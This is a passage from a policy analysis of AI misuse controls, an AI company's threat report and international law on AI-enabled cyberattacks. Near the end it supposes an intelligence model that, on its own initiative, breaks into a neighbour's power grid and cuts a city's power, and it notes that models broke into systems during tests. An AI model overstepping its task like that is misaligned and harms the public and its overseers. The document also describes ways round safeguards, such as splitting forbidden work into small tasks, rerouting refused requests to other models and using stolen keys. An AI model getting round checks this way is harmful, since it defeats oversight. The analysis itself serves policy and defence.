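The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer reason to spend at most $50 million a year on removing the risk, a tenth of the expected harm. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would have even less reason to be careful.

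Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap. American nuclear law requires reactor operators to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, to pay into a shared fund. It also caps the industry's total liability, which leaves Congress to decide what happens to losses above the cap. An AI scheme could work similarly, and insurers might refuse to cover developers with poor safeguards. But insurers have almost no history of claims to base prices on, and would probably exclude the worst catastrophes unless the government agreed to share the loss.

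## Duties on users and on the companies that serve them

Developers face most of the fines, lawsuits and orders to stop. Users are bound by criminal law and by the terms they accept when they open an account. Companies enforce those terms with identity checks, monitoring and bans, though statutes require very little of this.

### Law and company policy

| Layer | What it does | Status today |
| --- | --- | --- |
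| Criminal law | Punishes hacking, fraud and other crimes, with or without AI | Law |
| Terms of use | Forbid listed uses | Contract |
| Identity checks | Establish who the customer is | Company policy in the United States, law in China |
| Approved access | Reserves risky abilities for vetted users | Company policy |
| Account monitoring | Looks for signs of misuse | Mostly company policy |
| Bans | Cut off people who break the terms | Company policy in the United States, law in China for illegal uses |
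| Reports to authorities | Tell officials about serious misuse | US law for child sexual abuse material, mostly voluntary otherwise |

Breaking into someone else's computer is a federal crime in the United States whether the intruder writes the code or has a model write it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created no new offence, but it told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking. Levi and colleagues list the relevant statutes, which cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Prosecutors still have to identify and catch the hacker. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, such as social scoring, and the ban applies to organisations that use a system as well as those that sell it.

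American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, but AI companies have no general duty to report a customer who asks for help breaking into a power company. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only critical safety incidents, so a developer that catches a foreign spy before anyone is hurt does not have to report it.

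China has put more of these duties into law. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal must restrict or end the service, keep records and tell the authorities. Separate rules on AI-generated content require providers to verify users' real identities. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), guidance from the national standards committee TC260, also calls for tracing how customers use AI, to prevent its use in making weapons of mass destruction. Identity checks, record-keeping, reporting and tracing also help the state find its critics.

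### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends a request to its models, including through a cloud provider or another company's product. The latest revision took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and more general.

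| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's permission, malware, attacks on critical infrastructure | Destroying, compromising or breaching another's system | Helping with phishing or malware |
| Weapons | Designing, making or testing weapons, including targeting software | Developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones | Helping with terrorism, violent extremism or illegal activity |
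| Surveillance | Tracking people without consent, or building tools to do so | Monitoring or profiling people without authorisation | Tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Influence operations | Fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsors | Election interference, impersonation, political campaigning | Deception and misinformation |

These contracts forbid some things that no law forbids. A Chinese engineer who uses Anthropic's model to specify a torpedo defence for his own navy is breaking Anthropic's terms, though probably not Chinese law. The penalties are much lighter than a court's. Anthropic can warn a user, slow down their access, or suspend or close the account. An intelligence officer using a false name would only have to open another account. Anthropic and OpenAI can also agree different terms with government customers.

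### Checking who the customer is

For most accounts, a company has little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could ask consumers for more, including a picture of an identity document. IT Question Answer's *Anthropic Updates Privacy Policy to Allow Identity Verification for Claude Users* points out that the policy didn't specify what would trigger a check. Anthropic has since given examples, such as signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, like China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

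Cloud providers matter here because they resell access to developers' models and rent out the chips on which customers can run open-weight models. Their contracts also forbid misuse. For example, Google's July 2025 terms for cloud customers ruled out illegal and fraudulent purposes (Google, 2025). But agreeing to such terms does not establish a customer's identity.

The US government has been trying to require such checks for years. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule making cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to collect names, addresses and payment details, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising it, and no general duty of this kind appears to be in force. Sanctions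 law forbids American companies to deal with certain people, which gives providers a reason to screen customers but doesn't prescribe how.

A rule for foreign customers would in practice affect every customer, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking. Anthropic ran into the same problem when the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. Criminals still open accounts through shell companies, but the checks make crime slower and more expensive and leave records for investigators.

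### Approved access

A company can grant dangerous requests from people it has vetted while refusing them from everyone else. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, whose members get models with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions after looking at the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

The case for vetting users is strongest in biology, because a request from someone developing a vaccine can match one from someone developing a weapon. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. However, vetting can confirm that a virologist works at a real institute but may not reveal what the institute will do with the results. Even the virologist may not know. Soviet scientists, for example, worked on biological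 weapons for years believing that their research was defensive.

### The threat report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of what a company finds when it monitors its users. Published on 10 September, it covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models by competitors. It describes notable cases, which Anthropic says are not typical misuse, and gives no total for accounts banned or attempts blocked.

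It linked many of the operations to states, with varying confidence.

| Operation | Anthropic's assessment of who was behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Hacking of more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage |
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur armed groups in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) |
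| Handbooks for targeting US naval forces | An actor linked to Iran |
| Tools for identifying and profiling Iranians | Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
| A phone interception system covering about 25 million SIM cards | A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, including ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) |

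In both cases, AI did work that used to need specialists. In the Russian case, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. In the Uyghur operation, the operator used Claude to write to people in Syrian Arabic, a language the operator did not speak.

Some of the most capable groups had no confirmed state backing. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, with one writing the code and another checking it. After a test that seems to have failed, the cell returned within hours to ask Claude why. A Chinese-speaking hacking group included two undergraduates, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates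 who carried it out.

Anthropic attributes most of its discoveries to internal detection and investigation but gives little detail. In one case, a classifier that screens requests blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Other operators revealed who they were, such as Iranian propagandists who hid their location but repeatedly named their employers to Claude.

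Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the operations and used the findings to improve its detection. It also shared information with other developers and with governments when it thought this appropriate. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes AI companies as "unlikely intelligence agencies". They have none of the legal duties or oversight of real intelligence agencies, and Anthropic decided for itself which governments to tell and what to publish.

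### Misuse that nobody saw

A developer can report only the misuse it finds. Suppose it uncovers 50 operations in a year. If it catches half of them, another 50 went unseen. If it catches one in twenty, the number is 950:

50 ÷ 5% − 50 = 950

Nobody knows what share of misuse companies detect, but there are signs that it is well below 100%. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report from outside tips, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

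Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Better safeguards may explain this. But the public had Fable 5 for only about two months of the period, and Mythos was never on general sale, so there was less misuse to find.

Anthropic also can't track what an operation produces once it leaves the platform. It can't tell whether the ghost-written testimony reached its intended audience, or how much a spy would have achieved without Claude. Outsiders have to take most of its attributions on trust because it withholds the conversations behind them.

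The company has an interest in how all this looks, since detailed accounts of bans make its safeguards look good and it uses the section on copying to accuse its Chinese competitors. But it also admits several failures it could have left out, and others have corroborated parts of the report. Microsoft had already described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) notes that three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic copying the same week.

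### Getting around the controls

The simplest way to evade the rules is to use a false identity. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used thousands of accounts. Document checks make this harder, but one criminal group was already tricking real people into completing other companies' identity checks, then taking over the verified sessions.

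Resellers buy access to a model, often with stolen cards, and pass on requests from many customers through one account, which hides the individual users from the developer. Hackers also steal the digital keys that businesses use to connect to a model, so the business is billed for the attack and appears to be the attacker. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys.

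OpenAI now requires platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A law could go further by making every such platform identify its customers and keep records. That would help with companies that have a lawful business to protect, but not with a criminal reseller in a country that ignores the rule.

Users can also divide a forbidden project into parts that look harmless. Claude refused nine in ten of one Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent once he split the work into smaller tasks. A Russian buyer of military goods mostly needed price quotations and supplier lists, which are ordinary business requests. To detect such projects, a company has to store and review an account's history instead of judging each message alone. Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their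 conversations, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* now override those arrangements for certain models.

Even a complete history shows only what happened at one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) warns that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Such a refusal stops the work only if no other model will do it. The developers of the chikungunya platform programmed it to send a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned them in May, but they were back within days.

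Developers could share lists of banned users, as they already share some findings. That would close off the easiest way around a ban, which is to switch to another company, but someone banned by mistake would then lose access at other companies too.

### Open-weight models

None of these controls applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because there is no account to monitor or ban. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* points out that Anthropic could discover and stop the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 only because the hackers used a proprietary model.

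Some operators in the September report had already prepared to lose access to Claude. The Malian interception system runs on models installed on site, so banning the consultant ended his design work with Claude but left the system running. A Chinese researcher who built software for suppressing air defences with default targets in Taiwan ran a local model alongside Claude.

Copying a closed model through distillation can have a similar effect. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in Alibaba's distillation campaign between May and July 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, people can use the copied abilities without Anthropic's supervision.

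A law can still reach some of these users. Large models need expensive hardware, which many people rent, so a cloud provider that knows its customers could at least tell the police who rented a server used in an attack. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, so the last practical chance to impose a condition is before the developer publishes the weights, and that condition may not apply to a foreign developer.

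Controls on accounts therefore work best while closed models are clearly stronger than open ones, because attackers must then choose between a better, monitored model and a worse, unmonitored one. The biology cases give some support for this. Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models, which helped mainly with clerical work and study planning.

### The privacy objection

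People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers. When a company monitors use, its software, and sometimes its staff, may read these conversations. Identity checks create a store of documents that would attract thieves. The checks also remove the anonymity that a dissident in Iran may depend on, although they are partly meant to catch security services.

Because serious misuse is rare, most of the people a monitoring system flags will be innocent. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning something dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

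90% × 1,000 = 900 dangerous users

0.1% × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000 innocent users

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. If staff opened every flagged account, they would read the private conversations of 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

Defenders of monitoring reply that a flag need not lead to a ban or human review. Further automated checks can narrow down the flagged cases first. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a combination of automated systems and human review, OpenAI offers appeals, and Anthropic says that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. Companies can also limit identity checks to risky abilities and suspicious accounts, so that ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, don't require identification.

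These are sensible limits, but in the United States they depend mostly on the companies' own promises. The September report also shows how far monitoring can reach. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Its investigation found sensitive material from people who did not know they were using an Anthropic product. A law that required monitoring should also limit how long companies keep conversations, who may read them and when companies may give them to a government.

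### Honest security researchers

People who defend computer systems, like those who attack them, look for flaws, write code to prove that a flaw matters, and study malware. Safeguards that block this work leave flaws for criminals to find with a less restricted model. Researchers who test AI models have a similar problem. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids unauthorized attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the companies can exclude the researchers most likely to embarrass them.

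Anthropic's policy allows researchers to do security work on their own systems, on other people's systems with the owner's permission, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its verification programme can then lift some of the blocks. An established security firm should be able to qualify, but a student, or a volunteer who maintains free software in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, will find it harder. Published criteria, quick decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company would help. A statute could require all three, and could also protect good-faith testing of the models themselves.

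More generous access also carries a risk, because a good record doesn't prove good intentions. One hacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

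## Defining a prohibited attack on another state

Anthropic can close a foreign spy's account for breaking its terms, but international law determines whether the spy's government acted unlawfully. A government that uses a model to black out its neighbour's capital is still bound by that law. States disagree, however, about several of the boundaries between lawful and unlawful acts.

Much of this law is customary: it comes from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Governments' published statements of how they read the rules are therefore important evidence. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), counts only 37 states that have published a position on cyberspace. Such statements are more common among NATO members. A recent survey by Agnes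 Kasper and Karine Veersalu, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that 17 of the 32 allies have their own statements and ten more rely on a joint EU declaration.

### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" by one state against another. A criminal gang's conduct can breach it only if the law attributes that conduct to a state. The Charter's drafters meant armed force and rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond it. A small bombing raid therefore counts as force, but a trade embargo does not, even if it ruins a country's economy.

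To apply this to computers, lawyers compare a cyber operation's "scale and effects" with those of conventional weapons. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, describes an emerging consensus that an operation is a use of force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. Israel gives the example of reprogramming a foreign railway's controls so that trains collide. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) lists operations that cause a nuclear meltdown, open a dam and cause a flood, or crash planes by interfering with air traffic control.

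States disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage can count as a use of force. Ireland says that significantly impairing critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, may be enough. France would consider who carried out the operation, how deep the intrusion went and what the target was, and says that penetrating its military systems to weaken its defences could qualify. Italy calls the question controversial. Germany thinks the vast majority of malicious cyber operations fall short of force. Brazil pointed out in 2021 that no state was known to have accused another of breaking this rule with a cyberattack, and took that as a reason for caution. But victims may have kept quiet to avoid public demands for retaliation, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think the law is.

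Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that only "the most grave" uses of force qualify. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, a cyber operation undoubtedly qualifies if it kills or seriously injures a number of people, or causes significant destruction. A state that suffers a lesser use of force has been wronged but may not respond with force, which helps stop border incidents from turning into wars.

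The United States rejects this distinction and maintains that any unlawful force permits self-defence. On this view, widening the definition of force to cover blackouts would also permit states to fight in more situations.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case, investigators trace the sabotage of a power grid to a foreign intelligence service long after power has been restored, when force is no longer necessary to stop the attack. Israel's statement says that a state defending itself against a cyberattack may use either cyber or conventional means. Force is also lawful if the UN Security Council authorises it or the state where it is used consents.

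### Intervention, sovereignty and spying

The ban on intervention covers many operations that fall short of force. To violate the ban, an operation must be coercive and must concern something that each state is free to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy.

The attacker's purpose can determine whether an attack is an unlawful intervention. In *Scenario 03*, a blackout hits tens of thousands of households during a dispute over how the victim state treats an ethnic minority. If the attacker wants to force the police to change their practices, the blackout is an unlawful intervention, even if the police change nothing. If the attacker only wants to test its malware, the same blackout probably isn't one. Evidence of the purpose is likely to be in the attacker's files.

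Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. Most NATO allies treat it as a rule that another state can break. The United Kingdom, with some American support, treats it as a principle that underlies other rules but is not itself a rule that a state can break. On the British view, an intrusion that involves neither force nor coercion might not break any general rule of international law.

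States that accept the rule still differ on how much harm it takes to break it, as many of their statements in CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* show. The African Union says that any unauthorised access to computer systems in another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does, and that a harm threshold would mostly benefit the states with the best hackers. France and China also count unauthorised penetration as a breach. Canada requires significant harmful effects, and says that making the victim reboot machines or reinstall an operating system probably doesn't qualify. Austria gives the example of spies who break into a foreign ministry, which then has to shut down, clean and restore its system. Austria considers this a violation, but Canada might well disagree, because the harm is so similar to that in its own example.

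Spying falls into this disputed area. No general treaty bans it in peacetime, and governments that jail foreign spies also employ their own. Canada says cyber espionage does not breach sovereignty, Austria says it may, and the African Union's rule would forbid any spying that involves breaking into a system. *Scenario 01* is about elections, but its collection of statements is more useful here than a general verdict because it shows that governments disagree.

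AI can increase the number of intrusions without changing how the law classifies each one. An intelligence service that once broke into 20 foreign networks a year might use AI agents to enter 2,000. Canada accepts that a series of operations can together cause enough harm to violate sovereignty, even if each would be lawful alone, so the increase could matter even to a government that sets a high threshold for a violation.

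### Once a war has begun

During a war, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides, whoever started it. It allows acts that would be unlawful in peacetime, such as cutting the power to an enemy missile base. But an army must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

The strictest of these rules apply to an "attack", which the allied statements define as an operation reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. *Twenty years on* (2022), by lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the meaning of "attack" and the protection of civilian data among the unsettled issues. If deleting data does not count as damage, an army could wipe a country's land registry without the operation legally being an attack.

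A complete ban on cyber operations in wartime might make things worse, since switching off a substation for a night is better for the people nearby than bombing it. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) acknowledges that such operations can let armies achieve their aims without necessarily harming civilians or wrecking infrastructure, but adds that belligerents also frequently use them to do harm.

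A cyber operation might by itself start an armed conflict in the legal sense, but according to CCDCOE's *Cyber operations as a trigger of the law of armed conflict*, a temporary, reversible attack on a power grid probably would not.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, consider a volunteer who tells a group of AI agents to find and exploit flaws in the network of a Russian military logistics company, then walks away. Under the ICRC's test, he loses protection only if he caused the harm in one step or took part in a concrete, coordinated operation. Saito and colleagues argue that he did neither, because the agents chose the machines, the flaws and the timing after he had left. He would therefore remain protected, as a weapons scientist does.

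One objection is that the volunteer picked an enemy and launched a weapon at it, as someone who lays a mine does. Saito and colleagues answer that a mine only carries out decisions its owner has already made. Their reading shows a gap in the ICRC's wording more than it shows that the volunteer is a bystander, but soldiers do need to know in advance whom they may shoot at.

### The UN's voluntary norms

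In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and all member states later endorsed them. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, an earlier group, formed in 2004, had failed to reach consensus because of American opposition.

Two of the norms apply directly to AI attacks. Under Norm F, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public, if the activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". Under Norm C, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. So if a government learns that AI agents in one of its data centres are attacking a foreign hospital for another state, it should step in.

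The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, from the United Nations working group that last reviewed the norms, still calls them "voluntary, non-binding". *Scenario 03* considers whether norm F has become customary law and concludes that it has not. States often attack one another's infrastructure, and other governments seldom condemn the attacks in legal terms. The experts' task was to propose voluntary norms, not to record existing law. The norm also covers only operations that international law already forbids, so following it does not require a state to give up anything lawful.

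Norm C has a stronger counterpart in law, the duty of due diligence, which forbids states from knowingly letting their territory be used to harm others. Most NATO allies think this duty already binds states, but the United Kingdom and the United States do not think it binds them in cyberspace.

Voluntary norms can still be useful. Officials can cite them in complaints, and governments can write them into their own laws. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) argues that the norms' influence depends mostly on whether governments do this, because agreement alone does not shape international security.

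Diplomats have started to ask whether the norms could be a model for military AI. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. In September, UNIDIR published Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), a study of what those talks could learn from the cyber talks. It highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building (steps such as exchanging contacts and information that make misunderstandings less likely).

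Some of the norms need little change to cover AI. Norm F doesn't mention any particular kind of software, so it already covers a model that attacks a grid. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues more generally that existing instruments can deal with AI without new mandates if they focus on behaviour and intent. But the words "intentionally" and "knowingly" fit poorly with a model that acts on its own, and rules copied from the norms would also lack force.

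The politics are not promising either. In the cyber talks that ended in 2025, the United States and Israel opposed detailed work on AI, arguing that it was outside the talks' mandate. The Geneva Centre expects the great powers' reluctance to make common rules to hinder the military talks too.

### Five uses of one model

Suppose a country's intelligence service uses the same frontier model in five operations against a neighbour with which it is at peace.

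| Operation | Likely classification | Main point of dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping the power grid | Lawful from public sources; possibly a breach of sovereignty from inside the network | Whether unauthorised access is enough for a breach |
| Stealing data | Espionage, not clearly unlawful | Whether the intrusion and the clean-up count as harm |
| Spreading forgeries before an election | Possibly unlawful intervention | Whether deceiving voters is coercion |
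| Shutting the grid for an hour | Probably a breach of sovereignty; intervention if meant to force a decision | Whether a loss of function without damage can be force |
| Causing deaths | Force, and an armed attack if grave enough | How much harm makes an attack grave |

The service can lawfully learn a lot about a grid by having the model read planning documents and satellite images. The law is less clear once the model enters the control network to look around. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon kept access to some American critical infrastructure for at least five years. Article 2(4) also forbids threats, but Japan describes a threat of force as a signal that a state will use force unless the other side gives in, and Finland requires a threat to be sufficiently precise. Secret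 access sends no signal, so planting a model in a foreign grid is among the least regulated steps on this scale, even though the model is then one instruction away from an attack.

The value of stolen data has little bearing on the law. Canada's position on espionage would cover the theft of a list of undercover agents as well as the theft of trivial data. Damage could change Canada's view, because it treats an intrusion as a breach of sovereignty if the harm forces the victim to repair or replace physical equipment.

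Wheatley notes in *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation* that international law has no specific rule against election interference, so the forgeries have to be judged under the general ban on intervention. NATO allies agree that tampering with an election by cyber means can breach that ban. A model that alters the vote count clearly takes a decision away from the voters, whereas a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe misleads them but leaves them free to vote as they like. Those who favour a wider reading of the ban reply that mass deception also takes away voters' control over the result. That reading makes it hard to explain why ordinary propaganda, which states have always spread, is lawful.

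The content of the forgery also matters. A fake official notice that gives the wrong polling day can stop people from voting at all. Canada lists running elections among the functions of government that other states may not significantly disrupt, whether or not they damage anything, so the notice could breach sovereignty even if it is not coercion.

The one-hour blackout has a precedent in the Industroyer malware, which cut power in Kyiv for about an hour in 2016. According to the guide, it is doubtful that even the days-long blackouts in *Scenario 03* amount to force, because nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The case for calling a one-hour blackout force is weaker still. There is a stronger case that it breaches sovereignty. The Czech position, which CCDCOE reproduces, treats any disruption of infrastructure with a significant impact on the economy or public health as such a breach.

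A reversible blackout can still kill people. Suppose 5,000 people in the area depend on ventilators at home, and the backup battery fails for one in a thousand:

5,000 × 0.1% = 5 deaths

The test for force includes deaths that are reasonably likely, and indirect consequences count. If the planners could have foreseen that deaths were reasonably likely, the operation was probably force from the start, even if every battery happened to work. This would be true even if they saw the operation as harmless because the model would restore power after an hour.

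Once people have died, the dispute is mostly about how grave the attack was. Finland says nobody can set a precise number. One death in a traffic accident after the lights failed would probably not justify a war, whereas hundreds of deaths in hospitals would. The United States would not need to consider how grave the force was, but its response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

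### Three ways to write a ban

AI laws mostly exempt the military, so a clearer prohibition would have to come from a treaty or a separate statute. Its drafters could define the forbidden act by its effect, its target, or the tool used and how independently that tool operates.

| Defined by | Example | What it would wrongly permit | What it would wrongly forbid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | Using a model to cause death, injury or serious damage in another state | Hidden access to a grid; attacks that fail | Lawful self-defence, without an exception |
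| Target | Using a model against another state's critical infrastructure | Attacks on companies that are not on the list | Defensive work at the owner's invitation; lawful wartime strikes |
| Tool or autonomy | Running a system that picks targets and acts without human approval | The same attack directed by people | Automated defence that has to act quickly |

A ban on effects is closest to existing law, so it adds little, but new technology won't make it obsolete. It has to cover expected effects as well as actual ones. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to try to disable the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they failed only by luck. A ban on actual harm alone would not have covered that attempt. Even if the ban covers expected effects, the service in the example could keep its model inside the grid indefinitely, since access alone hurts nobody.

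A ban that lists protected targets deals with this by making it unlawful to enter the grid at all, but the list is hard to write. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, spread through Ukrainian tax software and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Few drafters would have thought to protect a supplier of tax software. A list long enough to include one would forbid so much that states would ignore the ban.

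An electricity company may invite an allied government to search its network for intruders, using the same model an attacker would use, so a ban covering critical infrastructure needs an exception for the owner's consent. In wartime, the law of armed conflict sometimes permits an attack on a power station that supplies both a hospital and an air base. Norm F avoids these difficulties by forbidding only what is already unlawful, but a ban worded that way would be circular.

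Nayak and colleagues offer a detailed version of a rule based on autonomy. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that a state authorises to select its own targets from a set, and to choose its actions against them, without a person approving each one in real time. They then score how well the state controls it. The score is a weighted average of five marks between 0 and 1, for how well the state understands the system (25%), can predict it (25%), can stop it (30%), has time to step in (10%) and can audit it afterwards (10%). The system falls short if its score is below a threshold:

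threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which they set at 15. If π is 85%, the threshold is:

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.875

The threshold rises to 0.98 for a target that is certainly civilian. The 11 real operations they score get between 0.19 and 0.66. They also invent a carefully supervised defensive system, with a working off switch and outside review of its logs, and give it 0.91, which passes the lower threshold but fails the higher one. When they had three copies of a language model score the same system independently, it got 0.80 to 0.82 and failed both thresholds.

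They say the weights and the ratio are illustrative. The bigger difficulty is which cases the rule covers. Defensive software often has to act faster than a person can, so it scores badly for being hard to stop in time. The definition also excludes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, because hackers shut down part of it by hand, even though an automated attack would have affected residents in the same way.

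A state could also put a person in the loop for show. Someone who approves 2,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each:

28,800 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 14.4 seconds

Saito and colleagues add that such approval offers less protection as systems get better at framing the options they present. A rule that forbids "using AI" in an attack would instead be too broad, because it would treat an officer who had a model translate one email the same as one who let it run the whole operation.

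Autonomy is still a good reason for extra precautions. NotPetya had no built-in way to abort, and a system that nobody can stop is dangerous regardless of its intended target. But this is a better reason to require off switches and records than to define an attack by its autonomy.

The most workable ban would probably judge operations mainly by their expected effects, and add a short list of systems that states may not secretly enter in peacetime, such as those of hospitals, water suppliers, power grids and vote counting. It would make exceptions for the owner's consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence, and leave wartime operations to the law of armed conflict. The self-defence exception would have to keep the existing limits of necessity and proportionality, because otherwise any attacker could claim it. Of the five operations, the ban would forbid mapping the grid from inside,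 causing the blackout and causing the deaths. It would not change the legal status of most data theft and most forgeries.

The major powers might reject even that. Some of them have spent years gaining access to their rivals' grids and would have to give it up, and each would doubt that the others had withdrawn.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Suppose an intelligence agency asks its model to estimate how a neighbouring country's power grid would cope with a heatwave. The model breaks into the grid's control system to get better data, tests a switch, and cuts power to a city. This is now plausible, since models broke into real companies in 2026 while working on test questions.

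The agency can't avoid responsibility for the blackout by blaming the software. Nayak and colleagues point out that under the law of state responsibility, what a government body does is the state's act, whether a person or a machine carried it out. A private company's model would be treated differently, because the company's conduct is not normally the state's.

Whether the state has broken a rule depends on how that rule treats intent. An intervention requires a coercive purpose, and here there was none. Norm F covers only intentional damage. Canada's test for sovereignty, however, includes unintended consequences, so the blackout could be a breach if it did enough harm. To decide whether an act is a use of force, Australia looks at consequences that were "intended or reasonably expected". When the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran in 2003, it noted the lack of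 proof that a missile and a mine had been meant for American ships. That suggests a real accident would be hard to treat as an armed attack, even if people died.

For the rules that include expected consequences, the useful evidence is what officials knew when they started the model. Saito and colleagues divide instructions into five levels, from one that fixes the target, the method and every step to one that states only a goal. This helps to show how much the humans decided. It doesn't settle the heatwave case, because an instruction can leave everything open and still be innocent. The agency's test results would reveal more. Suppose they show that the model breaks into an outside system in 2% of such tasks, and the agency runs 200 of them. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is:

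1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

An agency with those results could hardly call the break-in unexpected, even though no single task was likely to cause one. An agency that never tested its model shouldn't benefit from not knowing the risk, so under a ban, whether a break-in counts as expected should depend on what reasonable testing would have shown.

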